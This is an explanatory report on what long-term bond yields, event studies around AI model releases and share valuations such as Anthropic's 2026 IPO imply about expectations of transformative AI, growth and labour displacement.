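Most earlier research had found that real interest rates and economic growth were only weakly related, or even moved in opposite directions. Chow and colleagues thought this was partly because researchers had looked at short-term rates. Central banks raise these to cool the economy, so high rates slow growth over a year or two. Expected growth should determine rates only over longer periods. Earlier researchers had also often estimated expected inflation from past inflation, but the two can differ widely. In September 2023, for example, American prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected them to rise only 2.7% over the next.

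Chow and colleagues instead used the yields on ten-year inflation-linked bonds. To cover more countries, they also took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted forecast inflation. They made a rough deduction for the risk of government default, and compared the resulting real rates with forecasts of growth over the next ten years from a survey covering 89 countries. The table shows how many percentage points higher the real rate was for each extra percentage point of expected growth. Each range covers both GDP and consumption growth.

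| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |

All of these numbers are positive, as the theory requires. The average for the changes is 0.53, about half of what the formula gives when γ is 1. At that rate, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would still raise real rates by about 15 points, although the data include no similar increase. An increase from 2% to 5% would raise them by only 1.6 points, which would be easy to miss because changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

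Chow and colleagues also found that high real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede 10 to 20 years of faster growth. This is weaker evidence than the number of points on their charts suggests, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. They say that higher expected growth causes higher rates, but as of the November 2023 draft they hadn't finished their test of this, which used announcements of new patents. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds that real rates are higher in countries with higher actual or expected growth.

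There is much less evidence on how expecting extinction affects interest rates, because bond markets have never operated while most investors expected it. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but a person who expects only their own early death can still save for their children, unlike someone who expects human extinction.

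Research on the Cold War gives mixed evidence on whether fear of nuclear war reduces saving. In their post, Chow and colleagues wrote that people who feared nuclear war saved less. In the draft ten months later, they reported that American surveys linked greater fear to more saving, while a comparison of 19 rich countries linked it to less. Either result would be hard to apply to AI, because many people might survive a nuclear war and need their savings.

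### The conclusion in 2023 and the 2026 version

When the post came out, 30-year real yields in the United States were about 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake. They thought bond prices were especially strong evidence against its arrival within ten years. They estimated that if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. They called their argument the best outside evidence on AI timelines, but only one of several models people should consider.

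They also tested Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2022 forecast, which put the median date for transformative AI at 2040. In a fuller model than the one above, her probabilities implied real rates much higher than the actual ones. The simple calculation also implies much higher rates. If an even chance of transformative AI by the end of 2040 meant an even chance that money would become worthless, it would have added 3.9 percentage points to an 18-year yield at the start of 2023.

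The 2026 version keeps the central claim that, in Christensen and Rudebusch's summary, either rapid growth or a threat to human survival would raise long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi report that that version's appendix also lists models in which expecting faster growth needn't raise rates. In some, people don't look ahead; in others, they care mainly about how their spending compares with other people's; and in others, new kinds of goods keep appearing.

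Halperin now draws a narrower conclusion than he did in 2023. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, he said that real yields were high by recent standards but far below what investors would demand if they expected 30% growth. He thought this ruled out the most extreme growth in the near future, but not a boom like that of the late 1990s. He said even 5% growth, which he would find astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates. In September 2025, he had said that he considered transformative AI much more likely than investors seemed to.

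### Whether believers can profit

The argument works only if investors who expect transformative AI trade on that belief. One way is to borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back after their price falls. An inflation-linked bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs about $55 at a real yield of 2% and $23 at 5%, so a trader could make $32 on each bond if yields rise from 2% to 5%. But if yields first fall to 1%, the price rises to $74 and the trader is down $19. Lenders may then demand more money than the trader has, forcing the trader to give up the trade before it becomes profitable.

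In the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin agreed that investors price distant events less accurately because few want to tie up their money for long enough to correct mistakes. For example, four years before an American presidential election, betting markets often give unrealistically high odds to people with no chance of winning. He therefore trusts bond prices more about the next few years than about the next 30, and he doubts scenarios like *AI 2027* because of them.

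The difficulty with this reply is that the trader profits only if yields rise while money is still useful. Nobody can collect after extinction, and a trader who wins in the middle of an enormous boom has little need for the money. The trade is therefore attractive only if other investors will change their minds well before transformative AI arrives. Chow and colleagues are right that a saver's reasoning is the same whether AI takes off slowly or quickly, but traders have much less reason to bet on a fast takeoff. Bond prices are therefore least likely to reflect short timelines that come with little warning.

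Halperin also argues that a few well-informed investors can set a price even if most people have never thought about AI, but they need enough money to do it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former debating partner of Halperin's, expects rates to rise, but his hedge fund reportedly had about $1.5 billion in September 2025, which is very little compared with a $1 trillion mispricing.

Investors might also lack information that AI companies keep secret. Halperin thinks large projects leak, and cites research on about 20 coups that the CIA organised during the Cold War. Shares in companies with an interest in the outcome did unusually well before the coups. But bond traders need to know what an unreleased model means for the economy in ten years, and an AI company's staff can know a great deal about the model and still disagree about that.

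### Whether anyone spends early

For most people, the obvious way to act on short timelines is to save less, because banks lend against current income and few people could borrow much on the promise of a boom. Halperin mentions the economist Anton Korinek, who told NPR that he and his wife were putting less money into their children's college funds. But other people Halperin knows in San Francisco want to save more, because they don't know what AI will do to their jobs.

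Fear of extinction wouldn't justify reckless borrowing, because a person who spends everything and then survives still has to repay the debt. The simple model already accounts for this, and in it a 10% chance of extinction within ten years raises the yield by only about one percentage point.

Real rates could rise even if no household changed its plans. Chow and colleagues cite a model in which investors look ahead but consumers don't. A ten-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the ten years. If they expect real short-term rates of 2% for five years and then 20% for the next five, once a boom is under way, they will want a real yield of about 11% on a ten-year bond today. This mechanism doesn't apply to a sudden extinction, because no period of high rates comes before it. The argument that expecting catastrophe raises rates therefore depends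 more on savers changing their behaviour in advance than the argument about a boom does.

Companies can also push up rates by borrowing to pay for AI data centres and chips. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was probably already happening, and cited a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has made a similar argument and in 2025 modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity.

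Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to lower costs and hold down inflation. Lower inflation by itself reduces nominal yields but not real ones. But Christensen and Rudebusch note that if the central bank can keep real rates low for a long time without overheating the economy, the long-run real rate must in effect be lower. The Federal Reserve controls short-term rates, so it could keep yields down for a while by acting on Warsh's view, even if he is mistaken.

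In a February 2026 poll of economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, reported in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% thought AI would probably have a negligible effect on the long-run real interest rate. Many of them may accept the formula but not expect AI to transform the economy.

### Whether new goods keep money valuable

The argument that an AI boom would raise interest rates assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth also brings better goods. If AI leads to a drug that adds 20 healthy years, a dollar may be worth more after the boom than before it. People would then save to afford the drug, and interest rates could fall. The economist Philip Trammell similarly argues that a rich member of the Mongol Empire's Golden Horde had little to spend extra money on besides another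 horse, while a rich person today has far more to buy.

In the simple model with γ equal to 1, becoming ten times richer makes an extra dollar worth a tenth as much. If new goods make each dollar ten times as useful, the two effects cancel and the boom does not raise the yield. The risk of extinction would still raise it, because people who die cannot benefit from the new goods.

Halperin considers this one of the two or three best objections, but doesn't think it overturns the argument. People invented new goods throughout the period he studied, and faster growth still went with higher real rates. He also expects people to be able to afford the new goods without having saved for them, since at 30% growth the average income doubles about every two and a half years.

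The second reply is convincing for goods that become cheap quickly, but less so for anything that stays scarce, such as a treatment that only a few clinics can provide in the first years, because everyone else's income will have risen too. The first reply assumes that AI will produce the same mix of new goods and larger quantities of existing goods as past growth did. Halperin said he knew of no definitive research on that past mix.

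### Whether the gains go to people who save them

The simple model uses one saver to represent everybody, but AI might make a few people very rich and leave many others without work. Chow and colleagues replied in 2023 that wealthy people have the most influence on prices, so rates should still rise if they expect to get even richer. They also argued that growth of 30% a year couldn't happen without benefiting the whole economy.

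The first reply assumes that rich people will want to spend their gains early. The economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) assumes instead that households save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer, which research on wealthy households supports. In his model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, an AI boom makes investors richer, and their search for somewhere to put their savings pushes interest rates down. The low rates then help keep share prices and AI investment high. Rates can fall this way even if everyone's spending is rising.

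In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). AI in the model moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds gain little from this and may lose their wages, so they want to save. The extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

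Such a large gap needs an explanation, because shareholders could make a lot of money by borrowing cheaply from worried workers. Suppose γ is 2 and impatience is 1%. Workers who expect their spending to fall by 1% a year would lend at a real rate of −1%, while shareholders certain that theirs would grow by 10% a year would pay up to 21% to borrow. Shareholders would compete for loans and drive the rate up. For the rate to stay near zero, they must be unable to borrow enough to raise it, or their gains must be so uncertain that they want safe savings too.

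On the podcast, Halperin accepted that fear of unemployment could hold rates down for a time, but replied that a ten-year yield also covers the later years. If AI makes a small group very rich within five years, their growing consumption should determine rates over the next five, and the ten-year yield should reflect at least that second half. Maresca's results conflict with this argument. In his model, yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when the economy adopts AI very quickly.

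*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates. It assumed that AI would take over workers' jobs and that each household's share of the resulting income would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived. Households would then compete to own capital beforehand, even at a poor direct return, and one-year interest rates would rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Both models have AI taking income away from workers, so unequal gains alone don't determine which way rates move. The direction also depends on who can buy the assets that will pay off and how risky those assets are.

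## What bond yields have done

Yields move for many reasons unrelated to AI, including wars, inflation and government borrowing. Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how yields moved around the release of major new models. The July 2026 version of their paper examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such a model. On average, US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The simple model of saving predicts that yields would rise if the releases were good news about AI.

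### Yields around 30 model releases

An event study compares a price before and after a type of news, such as the release of an AI model. A single release is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price that week. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Over many releases, the effects of unrelated news should roughly cancel out, as long as that news doesn't tend to coincide with the releases.

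Andrews and Farboodi added up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, and repeated the calculation with 15 days on each side. They started before the release because news can leak. METR, for instance, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release.

The longer windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period had only about 800, so the average trading day fell inside more than two windows. In 2025, which had 16 of the releases, the average was nearly four. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats the change in yields on a day inside several windows as the sum of those releases' effects. This works fully only if every release affects yields in the same way, which they admit is a simplification.

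To see whether chance could explain the fall, they replaced the real release dates with random ones, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and repeated this 5,000 times. A p-value of 4% means about 4% of the random sets gave a result as extreme as the real one. In a second test, they kept the real spacing between releases and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test requires extra data at the end, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

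Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress. They used predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus of when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median predicted date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many bonds at once.

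| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8% | 15% |
| Good news (17) | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| Bad news (13) | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Economists usually want a p-value below 5%. The fall in yields around all 30 releases meets that standard in only one of the four tests, while the fall around good news meets it in three. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall further when the Metaculus date moved earlier by more. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the rank correlation between the falls in yields and the shifts in date was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both ranked the releases in the same order. In the longer window it was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

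The result for good news passed most of the other checks. Dropping any one release barely changed its size, though dropping certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant. It also held at longer maturities after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and news sentiment, and when they drew the random dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. This is fairly good evidence that bond investors respond to AI, but weaker evidence of how much, since 30 closely spaced events are a small sample.

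### Why good news would lower yields

In the simple model, yields fall if investors expect slower growth or see a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. With γ equal to 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If growth expectations didn't change, it would instead have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

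Both numbers become hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. The first comes to 1.47 points, which would cancel most of an economy's normal growth. The second comes to 2.93 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about 26% over ten years, unless they raised their estimates between releases. Few investors can have put the chance that high in November 2022.

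At maturities of nine years and more, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome would have moved both equally, so it can't fully explain the gains. The difference suggests that investors also lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

Investors may instead have been worried about jobs. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that people expect AI to disrupt the labour market, and the bond manager PIMCO argues that households at greater risk of losing their jobs save more and want safer investments. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign that releases made investors less certain about total consumption. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because workers can fear for their own incomes while expecting the economy as a whole to do well. In Maresca's model, for example, AI's gains go mainly to shareholders.

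None of this explains why yields didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "bad" releases and 1.3 around the 17 "good" ones. But almost all of that difference came from releases in 2022 and 2023, because from autumn 2023 the forecast stayed above 95% and had little room to rise.

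### Whether AI makes government debt safer

Another explanation is that faster growth makes it easier for the government to repay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 article by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that yields should therefore fall on good AI news. Tax revenue rises with incomes, while Medicare spending depends mostly on how many people turn 65. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

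They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4%. In their model, faster growth also raises real interest rates, but the benefit to the government's finances outweighs that effect. They write that yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced this in, although a breakdown in the same article adds up to about 100.

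Under this theory, much smaller changes of belief can explain the moves in yields than under the simple model. Kung and Paron used an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, in which the ten-year yield fell by an average of nine basis points around each release. If each extra 0.1 points of expected growth lowers the yield by 70 to 100 basis points, investors would have to expect only about 0.01 points more growth after each release.

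If government debt became safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper. The price of that insurance, which investors buy through credit default swaps, showed no consistent change around releases. These swaps don't cover inflation, and a government in trouble may be more likely to let inflation reduce its debts than to default. But yields also fell on inflation-linked bonds, which protect their owners from inflation.

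The extra yield on company bonds over government bonds didn't widen after good news. It would have widened if only government debt had become safer, though AI might also have made the companies safer, which would hide the effect. PIMCO attributes about half the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for lending long-term. Safer government debt would lower that premium, but so would nervous households looking for somewhere to put their savings.

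The theory also requires the government to keep the extra revenue. Kung and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Investors who expected Congress to do the same would have little reason to value the debt more highly.

### Opposite results for open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed-weight, meaning the company keeps the model's internal numbers secret and sells access to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, January 2026) repeated the exercise with 24 closed and 23 open models, adding releases from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

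Long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about ten around the median open release, over a window of 15 trading days on each side. The change was close to zero when both kinds were combined.

If investors were simply responding to better AI, the two kinds of release should have moved yields in the same direction. Open models are usually less advanced, but Björkegren found that the bond response did not differ meaningfully with a model's performance or its distance from the best model available. Chinese open models had effects similar to those of other open models. The response also depended little on whether AGI forecasts had moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that the fall in yields was concentrated around good news.

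Björkegren's results fit explanations that depend on who benefits from AI. A closed model may mean large profits for one company and its shareholders, who save much of what they gain. An open model lets thousands of companies build their own systems, and they may borrow to do so, which would push yields up. The results fit the safer-debt theory less well, because growth from open models would also bring in tax revenue.

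The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain half of the finding, because in some of Björkegren's tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The pattern was also weaker in inflation-linked bonds, so part of it reflects changing inflation expectations. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which publish their models' weights, they still found a fall in yields around good news, but it was less statistically significant. If Björkegren is right, though, adding up the changes in yields over all releases largely removes both the puzzle and the implausibly large changes in belief.

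### The rise to a 24-year high

None of these studies except PIMCO's covers releases after 2025. Yields rose sharply in 2026. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 4.1% in early December 2025, judging by the yearly change given in the German article *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026). By early October 2026 it had reached 5.34% and the 30-year yield 5.69%, Financial Express reported. Both were the highest since 2002. *10-year Treasury note yield hits highest level since 2002* (Conlon and Bhaimiya, 2026) reports that they rose slightly further on 7 October.

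| Date | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | About 4.1% | |
| 7 October 2026 | 5.35% | 5.72% |
| 15 October 2026 | 5.10% | 5.43% |
| 4 December 2026 | 5.02% | 5.38% |

The December figures come from Boursorama's *Les rendements des bons du Trésor américain reculent*. Yields fell that day after a report that the US had unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November, but remained only about a third of a percentage point below their peak.

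Real yields matter more for AI timelines, and they rose too. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the 30-year real yield was near an 18-year high of about 3% in August. On 3 December, two-year TIPS yielded 2.81%, ten-year TIPS 2.93% and 30-year TIPS 3.31%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). The 30-year real yield has roughly doubled from about 1.6% in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues first made their argument.

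Expected inflation explains little of this. Carew's *US yields close to flat as investors await November jobs report* (3 December) reported that the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields implied inflation of only 2.13% a year over the next decade. Inflation could still have raised real yields indirectly, because central banks raise short-term rates to fight it. The war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, and in September the Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time since 2023.

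### How much of the rise AI caused

Strategists at the bank ING estimate that AI caused about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, and that inflation and government deficits mattered more. They attribute about 70% of AI's share to expectations that it would raise productivity and long-run growth, and another 25% to AI companies' borrowing. They reason that investors expect companies to borrow and invest more as they become more productive, and that this expectation can raise real yields years before any productivity gain appears in the statistics.

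The ten-year yield rose by 99 basis points in the year to 3 December. A fifth of that is about 20 basis points, of which 14 would come from expected productivity and five from AI borrowing. These figures are only a rough guide, because ING was explaining an earlier stretch of the rise.

Others give AI borrowing a much larger role. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, Robertson reports. Investors have a limited amount of money to lend, so the government has to offer a higher yield to compete. PIMCO's president, Christian Stracke, thinks AI's demand for capital, not inflation, drove the rise, according to Financial Express. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expect these financing needs to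 be large and persistent. They point out that AI can also add to the supply of long-term debt less visibly, such as when borrowers swap floating-rate loans for fixed rates.

The US government still borrows far more than the big AI companies. Its 2026 deficit was about $1.9 trillion in the figures Robertson cites, nearly nine times what those companies had raised by August. Merrill's strategists, whom Financial Express also quotes, list AI debt among the factors affecting yields, along with government borrowing, persistent inflation and lower bond purchases by the Federal Reserve. They note that US government debt rose sharply between 2007 and 2020 while the ten-year yield fell from about 5% to below 1%, so more borrowing doesn't always mean higher yields.

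An analysis from Stracke's own company points the other way. The ten-year yield rose by 51 basis points between 27 February, just before the war began, and 27 May. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* attributes 38 of those to changing expectations of short-term rates and only 13 to a higher term premium. Heavy sales of long-term bonds would mainly raise the term premium, so AI borrowing can't have been the main direct cause in those months. It may have mattered more later, when companies had sold more bonds. But MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that AI debt competes most directly with Treasuries when investors see it as almost equally safe. By September the extra yield on many of these companies' bonds had begun to rise, which suggests investors saw them as less safe.

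AI spending can also raise yields by overheating the economy. One investment manager quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put the companies' capital spending at $750–850 billion a year and compared it to a federal stimulus package. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, told a House committee that the AI investment boom was a major source of price pressure. His view that AI will eventually hold inflation down is consistent with this, because data centres use up workers, equipment and electricity years before they make other companies more productive. Austan Goolsbee, another Federal Reserve official, warned in May that AI could produce stagflation, a mix of high inflation and weak growth.

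More and more central bankers also think that AI will raise the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. PIMCO tested this view by adding up changes in the real interest rate that markets expect five to ten years ahead. Since January 2023, that rate had risen by about 100 basis points. It fell by about 100 basis points in total on the 43 days with major model releases, so it rose by about 200 on all other days combined.

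That makes ING's estimate of the productivity effect look doubtful, since it requires good news about AI to raise yields. But if the rate normally moves by about six basis points a day, 43 random days would typically add up to a rise or fall of around 40 basis points, so a fall of 100 is unusual but not impossible. Investors also learn most of what they know about AI's effect on the economy on other days, for example when companies report their sales or announce new data centres. If that news raised yields by more than the releases lowered them, ING and PIMCO could both be right. It is therefore uncertain whether AI has raised or lowered yields overall, and ING's figure of one fifth is better treated as a guess than as a measurement.

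### The fall in October

In the week to 16 October, investors sold AI shares and bought government bonds. The ten-year yield fell by about 17 basis points while the Nasdaq 100 share index lost 5.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles*. Yields and technology shares had not both fallen that much in a single week since April 2025.

The fall was surprising because two reports that week showed higher inflation than expected, which would normally push yields up. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, concluded that investors had begun to doubt that the AI investment boom could last, and so expected slower growth. John Briggs, a strategist at Natixis, said instead that investors who are losing money on AI companies' bonds will buy fewer new ones, so the companies will borrow less and compete less with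 the government for investors' money.

Both explanations imply that the AI boom had been holding yields up. But people often buy government bonds when shares fall, whatever the cause. Some traders also had to buy because they had bet heavily on bond prices falling further. Steven Barrow of Standard Bank called the rally a "red herring", since inflation was still a threat.

In the event studies, yields fell after good news about what AI could do, and in October they fell after bad news about whether AI investment would pay. These findings are compatible because a better AI model may make workers more anxious or government debt safer, while doubts about the investment boom reduce borrowing and spending now. So nobody can infer optimism about AI directly from the direction of bond yields.

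### How far yields are from a 2027 scenario

Suppose ING is right that AI added about 20 basis points to the ten-year yield. The formula for turning a yield into a probability then gives

1 − e^(−0.002 × 10) ≈ 2%

as the extra chance that money will be nearly worthless within ten years. Counting only the 14 basis points from expected productivity, since a company can borrow heavily without anyone expecting transformative AI, the answer is 1.4%. Attributing the whole 99-point rise to AI would give 9.4%.

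ING's account is about faster growth, and those 14 basis points can also be read as a sign of it. In Chow and colleagues' data, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with real rates about half a percentage point higher. Fourteen basis points would then mean about a quarter of a percentage point more growth a year. That would be very valuable over a few decades, but it is far below the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues count as transformative.

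For a scenario as early as *AI 2027*, the two-year yield is more informative than the ten-year yield. In the scenario, superintelligence has already started to transform the economy by the time a bond maturing in December 2028 pays out. The table shows how much a 10% chance that money is worthless by then should add to each real yield.

| Maturity | Real yield on 3 December 2026 | Effect of a 10% chance by December 2028 |
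|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.81% | +5.3 points |
| 10 years | 2.93% | +1.1 points |
| 30 years | 3.31% | +0.4 points |

The two-year yield is the lowest of the three, though it should be far above the others if investors took such a scenario seriously. Even if AI accounted for the entire 2.81% real rate, the implied chance of the scenario would be only about 5.5%.

A two-year yield depends heavily on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, so it could stay low for a while even if many people had begun to expect ordinary economic life to end. Those people would have good reason to spend their money quickly, which would push up prices. But the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds implied inflation of only about 2% a year over those two years.

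Investors could still think AGI will arrive very soon if they expect it to take longer to affect their lives. Suppose they gave TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range. If they thought half of those cases would make money worthless by December 2028, the two-year real yield should be 9.6 percentage points higher than without AI, which the market plainly doesn't show. If they thought only one in ten would, the yield should be 1.8 points higher, and a yield of 2.81% doesn't rule that out.

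## What share prices say about AI profits and displaced work

Share prices contain information about automation that bond yields don't, because they depend partly on which companies profit from AI and which lose customers to it. Treasury bonds promise the same payments whether or not any AI company makes money.

### Why AI can move a share either way

Suppose a company will pay its shareholders D dollars next year, the payment will grow at a rate g every year after that, and investors want a yearly return of r. Adding up all the future payments, each reduced for the wait, gives the company's value:

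P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … = D ÷ (r − g)

With r at 9% and g at 5%, a company that will pay out $10 billion next year is worth $250 billion. If AI raises g to 6%, the value rises to $333 billion. But faster growth across the whole economy tends to raise interest rates. In Chow and colleagues' data, real rates were about half a point higher for each extra point of expected growth. That would raise r to 9.5% and reduce the company's value to $286 billion. If rates rose by two points instead, as the saving formula implies when γ is 2, the company would be worth only $200 billion, less than the original $250 billion.

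Shareholders may also never receive the profits. A competitor could take the customers, a government could tax or seize the company, or a catastrophe could leave no shareholders to pay. If the annual chance of losing everything is h, the value is roughly D ÷ (r + h − g). In the example with r at 9.5% and g at 6%, an h of 1.5% cuts the value from $286 billion to $200 billion.

Competition is already a problem for AI companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) cites a survey in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission, and it warned investors not to see the investment in "purely transactional terms".

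### What Anthropic's price requires

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic became the first leading model developer to sell shares to the public, at $83 each. It raised a record $81.3 billion, and another $26 billion privately. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, valuing the company at $1.75 trillion including employees' options and restricted shares, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). They fell below $83 the following week, then recovered to $110.76 on 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). At that price the company was worth about $2 trillion.

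Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. At October's pace, its annual revenue would be $81 billion. It has promised to spend about $900 billion on computing by 2045, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about $47 billion a year, compared with nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026.

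The formula above doesn't work for a company growing this fast, because g is larger than r. A simpler method is to calculate what the company must earn later to justify its price now. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year after inflation, Anthropic pays them nothing for ten years, and the company is then valued at 20 times its yearly profit. It must be worth $2 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ = $5.2 trillion in ten years, so its profit must be $260 billion a year. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $865 billion.

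For comparison, the Burning Glass Institute counted about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States. At an assumed $100,000 each per year, those jobs cost employers about $3.2 trillion a year.

| Return investors want | Yearly profit needed in ten years | Revenue needed | Yearly revenue growth needed | Revenue as a share of US office pay today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $260 billion | $865 billion | 27% | 27% |
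| 15% | $405 billion | $1.35 trillion | 33% | 42% |

These sums are enormous, but they don't require AGI. Anthropic sells to the whole world, and growth of 27–33% a year would be a sharp slowdown for a company whose revenue grew 47% in one quarter. How much work AI would replace depends on its price and on what customers use it for. If Anthropic charges half what a worker would, $865 billion of revenue could replace $1.7 trillion of pay, more than half the American total. But if customers mostly use AI for work that nobody was doing before, that revenue could replace almost no pay.

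A share price averages over possible outcomes, so investors with very different beliefs can accept the same price. An investor who expects Anthropic to grow steadily and one who thinks it will probably fail but might automate most office work could both pay $110 a share.

Nvidia's share price depends more directly on other companies' spending. The company was worth $3.6 trillion on 19 November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. In early December, shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, cost about 17 times their expected yearly earnings. At that ratio, Nvidia would need to earn about $210 billion a year to justify its value. That is 28% of the $755 billion that five big technology companies were expected to spend in 2026. Nvidia's value therefore depends on the building boom lasting, but not on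 AI doing any particular job.

### What the spending on data centres implies

Companies' capital spending also reveals what their managers expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up this spending for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and work out how productive AI must be to justify it.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
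|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment in the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

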